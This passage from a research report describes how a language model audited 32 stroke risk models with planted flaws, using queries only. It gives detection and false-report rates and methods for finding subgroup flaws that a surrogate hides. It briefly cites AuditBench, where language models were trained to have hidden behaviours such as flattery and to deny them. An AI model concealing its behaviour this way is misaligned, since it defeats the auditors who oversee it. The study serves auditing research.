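- In the second, they reversed an established risk factor such as age or drowsiness. If a patient's log-odds are *f* with the factor and *f*₀ without it, the flawed model returns *f*₀ − (*f* − *f*₀).
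- In the third, they added or subtracted 1 for everyone above an arbitrary cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

A change of 1 is large. Subtracting it turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It received no patient records and could not see inside the models. It could only run calculations and send made-up patients to a function that returned the model's log-odds. It had free queries, which many outside auditors lack. Its instructions were to produce a surrogate formula and a list of problems. They named the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions that typically took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the calculator.

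A program judged the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first audit. A reported subgroup counted as a find if at least half of all the patients in it or the planted subgroup were in both, and if the reported shift was at least half the true one. For a reversal, the auditor had to name the factor. For a step, it had to name the input, the direction and roughly the right cut-off.

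| Planted flaw | Audits by GPT-6 Astra that found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

Overall, the audits found the planted flaw 96% of the time. The three audits of each model always agreed on whether they found the flaw, so the evidence amounts to 24 independent cases, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%.

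Liu and Yang wrote the script in the last column for this purpose, and it also uses only queries. The script had an advantage because they knew which three kinds of flaw to search for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to design its own search and supply the medical knowledge. But since its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, the study doesn't show which auditor would do better on a flaw nobody had anticipated.

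### The missed reversal

All three failures involved the logistic regression for death, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty in judging where things are). In the version without the flaw, this disorder raised the log-odds of death by an average of 0.29. This effect was the smallest of the eight they reversed, and the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

Size may not fully explain why the audits missed the flaw. All three audits found the reversal of the atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) feature in one of the neural networks, which changed the log-odds of the affected patients by an average of 0.63, only slightly more than the 0.58 for the missed flaw.

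An auditor also needs medical knowledge to recognise a reversed effect, because it can be regular, whereas a subgroup or a step leaves an irregularity in the outputs. A surrogate can therefore copy a reversed effect exactly without the auditor noticing anything odd. The script found the reversal because it checked the direction of every factor on its list.

### Reports of problems that were small or absent

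GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and Liu and Yang's program could check 1,089 of them against the models. To check a reported step, for example, the program set the input just below the cut-off for every patient, then just above it, and compared the average outputs. The report passed if the average output moved at least 0.25 in the reported direction.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
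|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real, but smaller than 0.25 on average | 412 | 38% |
| Real for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

60% of the reports failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. In most of the failures, the step existed but was small. The breakdown into three categories of failure is less reliable than the overall rate, because Liu and Yang defined the categories after seeing the results.

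Audits of sound models produced more reports of problems than audits of flawed ones, averaging 17.3 against 10.0. The numbers were highest for boosted trees and the tree-based GAMs, whose curves consist of small steps. Only 3 of the 24 audits of sound models produced no reports.

When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it listed it first in 68 of 69 cases. The first item is therefore the obvious place to start, but its presence alone is weak evidence of a flaw. In the audits of sound models, the first item passed the check only 6 times, and 11 times it was not in the model at all. If 10 of 100 models had a flaw like the planted ones, then at these rates the first item would be the flaw for about 9 of them, but 79 of the 90 sound models would also have a first item. Discarding items that fail the check would still leave about 23 of those 79. Some of the 23 might be real faults, because "sound"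 means only that nobody planted a flaw in the model.

The audits of sound models also produced 601 relationships that GPT-6 Astra considered unexpected. Only 11% of them held in the patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. After Liu and Yang discarded relationships that did not hold in the training data either, the figure rose to 33%, about the same as for a simple regression scan (30%).

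### How far the detection rate carries over

The 96% applies to large, artificial flaws of three announced kinds, in models built from one dataset. Liu and Yang added these flaws to the models' outputs, so the flaws had exact edges and sizes. Flaws that a model learns from data can be fainter. Liu and Yang (2026) simulated such a flaw in *Computation, not weight access* by training a small network on labels that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients. The labels lowered the group's recorded risk by 3.0 in log-odds, but the network's predictions for the group fell by only 1.6. GPT-6 Astra still found the group in all three audits by query, and it reported no flaw in three audits of a network trained on correct labels.

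Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, also planted flaws through the training data. Their networks decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist, according to four rules. In some training sets, one rule applied only when another did, so the network learned to ignore the first, which is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, could test each network on up to 150 requests of its own design, and found these shortcuts as well as a shifted dose threshold. It could compare the networks' decisions with the written rules, which an auditor of a commercial risk score usually does not have.

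Some of their networks had a narrower flaw: they made the wrong decision on certain requests when the treated volume was between 212 and 216 cc. Volumes ranged from 80 to 400 cc, so 50 evenly spaced queries would be more than 6 cc apart and could all miss the flaw. Reading the networks' weights was also unreliable, as Claude Opus 5.5 found only one of three such flaws that way.

The way flaws are planted can change the detection rate a lot. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and to deny it. Their best automated auditor identified the behaviour in 58% of attempts overall, but in 87% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training in denial. Auditing a chat model differs from auditing a risk score, but detection rates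 for both depend on how researchers plant the flaws.

Liu and Yang did not test missing or label-defining features. GPT-6 Astra could vary all 25 inputs of every model, and the outcomes were events in the following six months, not the results of a rule applied to the inputs. Their instructions would probably not have exposed a label-defining feature either, because they asked for effects that contradict medical knowledge and steps with no clinical basis, and a model that applies the liver score to bilirubin has neither.

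### Why a close fit can hide a flaw

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds with an average *R*² of 0.976. An analyst's additive surrogate with only two pairwise terms reached 0.959. *R*² is an average over all patients and gives little weight to a small group, so a high value doesn't show that a surrogate is accurate for that group.

Suppose that a black box subtracts 1 from the log-odds of 8% of patients, and that belonging to this group is unrelated to the rest of the score. The variance this adds is

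0.08 × 0.92 × 1² = 0.074

If the black box's log-odds have a variance of 2, an assumed but plausible value, the flaw accounts for 3.7% of that variance. A surrogate that omitted the flaw but was otherwise perfect would have an *R*² of 0.963, so a surrogate with an *R*² of 0.96 could omit it entirely. If the shift were half as large, the flaw would account for only 0.9% of the variance.

The stroke results fit this calculation. The analyst's surrogate had no term for either subgroup planted in the logistic regressions, yet its *R*² was at least 0.968 for every version of those models, above the 0.95 standard of faithfulness that Liu and Yang had set in advance.

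The loss can be even smaller because the curves for the separate features reproduce part of the flaw. In the example of women with hemianopia, suppose half of all patients are women and 16% of each sex have hemianopia. The table shows how much of the planted change the best sum of curves reproduces.

| Group | Share of patients | Planted change | Change in the surrogate | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
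| Women with hemianopia | 8% | −1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Men with hemianopia | 8% | 0 | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| Women without it | 42% | 0 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Men without it | 42% | 0 | +0.08 | −0.08 |

The variance of the errors is 0.034, or 1.7% of the assumed total, so *R*² would be 0.983. The surrogate would also mislead a reader about men with hemianopia, whose risk the black box predicts normally.

### Readability against fidelity

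A longer surrogate can include a term for the combination of sex and hemianopia. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features, while the analyst's had 42 terms. The extra terms reduced the average error from 0.186 to 0.126 log-odds. Both surrogates fitted the neural networks worst, with *R*² values of 0.941 and 0.925.

A program can easily evaluate 128 terms, but a doctor cannot take them in at a glance. The short surrogate leaves the flaw in its errors, while the long one may include it as one product among many, making it easy to overlook. *Context-Adaptive Inference* suggests adding readable summaries to a complex surrogate, reporting the share of cases that a surrogate fits acceptably, and flagging regions where it is unreliable. An auditor can follow the last two suggestions with a short surrogate by reading its curves and searching its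 errors separately.

A model's owner can also deliberately make a surrogate omit a feature that the model depends on.

### Searching the errors by subgroup

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how unevenly GAM and tree surrogates fit different groups in data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. In most cases, the surrogate's rate of agreement with the original model for the worst-fitted group was within about 4 percentage points of the average. But for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, the GAM agreed with the network 13.5 percentage points less often for one racial group than on average.

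They also prove a relation between a surrogate's errors and the disparities it hides. Each model has a gap between its average prediction for women and its average prediction for men. The surrogate's gap differs from the black box's by the difference between the surrogate's average error for women and its average error for men, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. If the black box rates women 7 points higher than men on average and the surrogate rates them only 2 points higher, the surrogate's average errors for the two groups must differ by 5 points.

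Checking one feature at a time can miss flaws that are visible only in combinations of features. When a least-squares surrogate has its own term for sex, its errors average zero for women and for men separately on the records used to fit it. In the hemianopia example, the errors for women with the condition exactly cancel those for women without it.

This probably explains a result from Liu and Yang's simulation. They fitted an additive surrogate to the network with the under-recorded deaths and searched its errors in two ways. A regression tree missed the women farmers and selected patients with an extreme laboratory value. Splitting first on sex or occupation would have gained almost nothing, because the average errors for these features were close to zero. The other method was an exhaustive search of all combinations of up to three yes-or-no conditions, with an optional age limit. It found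 the group in under a second, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang designed this search knowing what form the flaw took.

An auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Fit a short surrogate and subtract its predictions from the black box's outputs on held-back records.
2. List every group defined by up to three conditions that contains enough patients, for instance 2% of them.
3. For each group, add a term to the surrogate that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, refit, and rank the groups by the size of that term's coefficient.
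4. Test the highest-ranked groups by querying the black box.

The coefficient in step 3 estimates the shift better than the group's average error, which was only −0.42 in the example although the true shift was −1. Liu and Yang switched from average errors to the coefficient in their stroke study before the first audit, after noticing that average errors understated the planted shifts. Thirty conditions already define 4,525 groups of this kind, so a few will rank high by chance or because the surrogate's curves fit poorly somewhere, which is why the auditor needs step 4.

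### Confirming a suspicion by query

To test the suspicion about women with hemianopia, the auditor takes a few thousand records, changes only hemianopia in each, from "no" to "yes", and compares how much the model's log-odds change for women and for men. If the surrogate's errors reflected a real flaw, the change will add 1 less to the log-odds for women than for men. Like the tests with blanked-out bilirubin and altered VPN recordings, this one doesn't depend on the surrogate, and it requires no outcome data.

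The altered records should describe patients who could exist. For example, the stroke models have four yes-or-no inputs for the type of stroke, and at most one can be "yes". An auditor who changes one to "yes" must set the others to "no".

An auditor also cannot tell from a query which group has the wrong prediction. A model that rates women with hemianopia 1 too low gives the same outputs as one that gives hemianopia a lower effect and rates men with it 1 too high. The auditor needs medical knowledge or an outcome model to decide between these descriptions.

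An auditor who has only a fixed set of scored records can come closest to a query by comparing pairs of real patients who differ in hemianopia but are otherwise alike. Few pairs will match on all 24 other inputs, and any of those inputs that differs could explain the difference in their scores.
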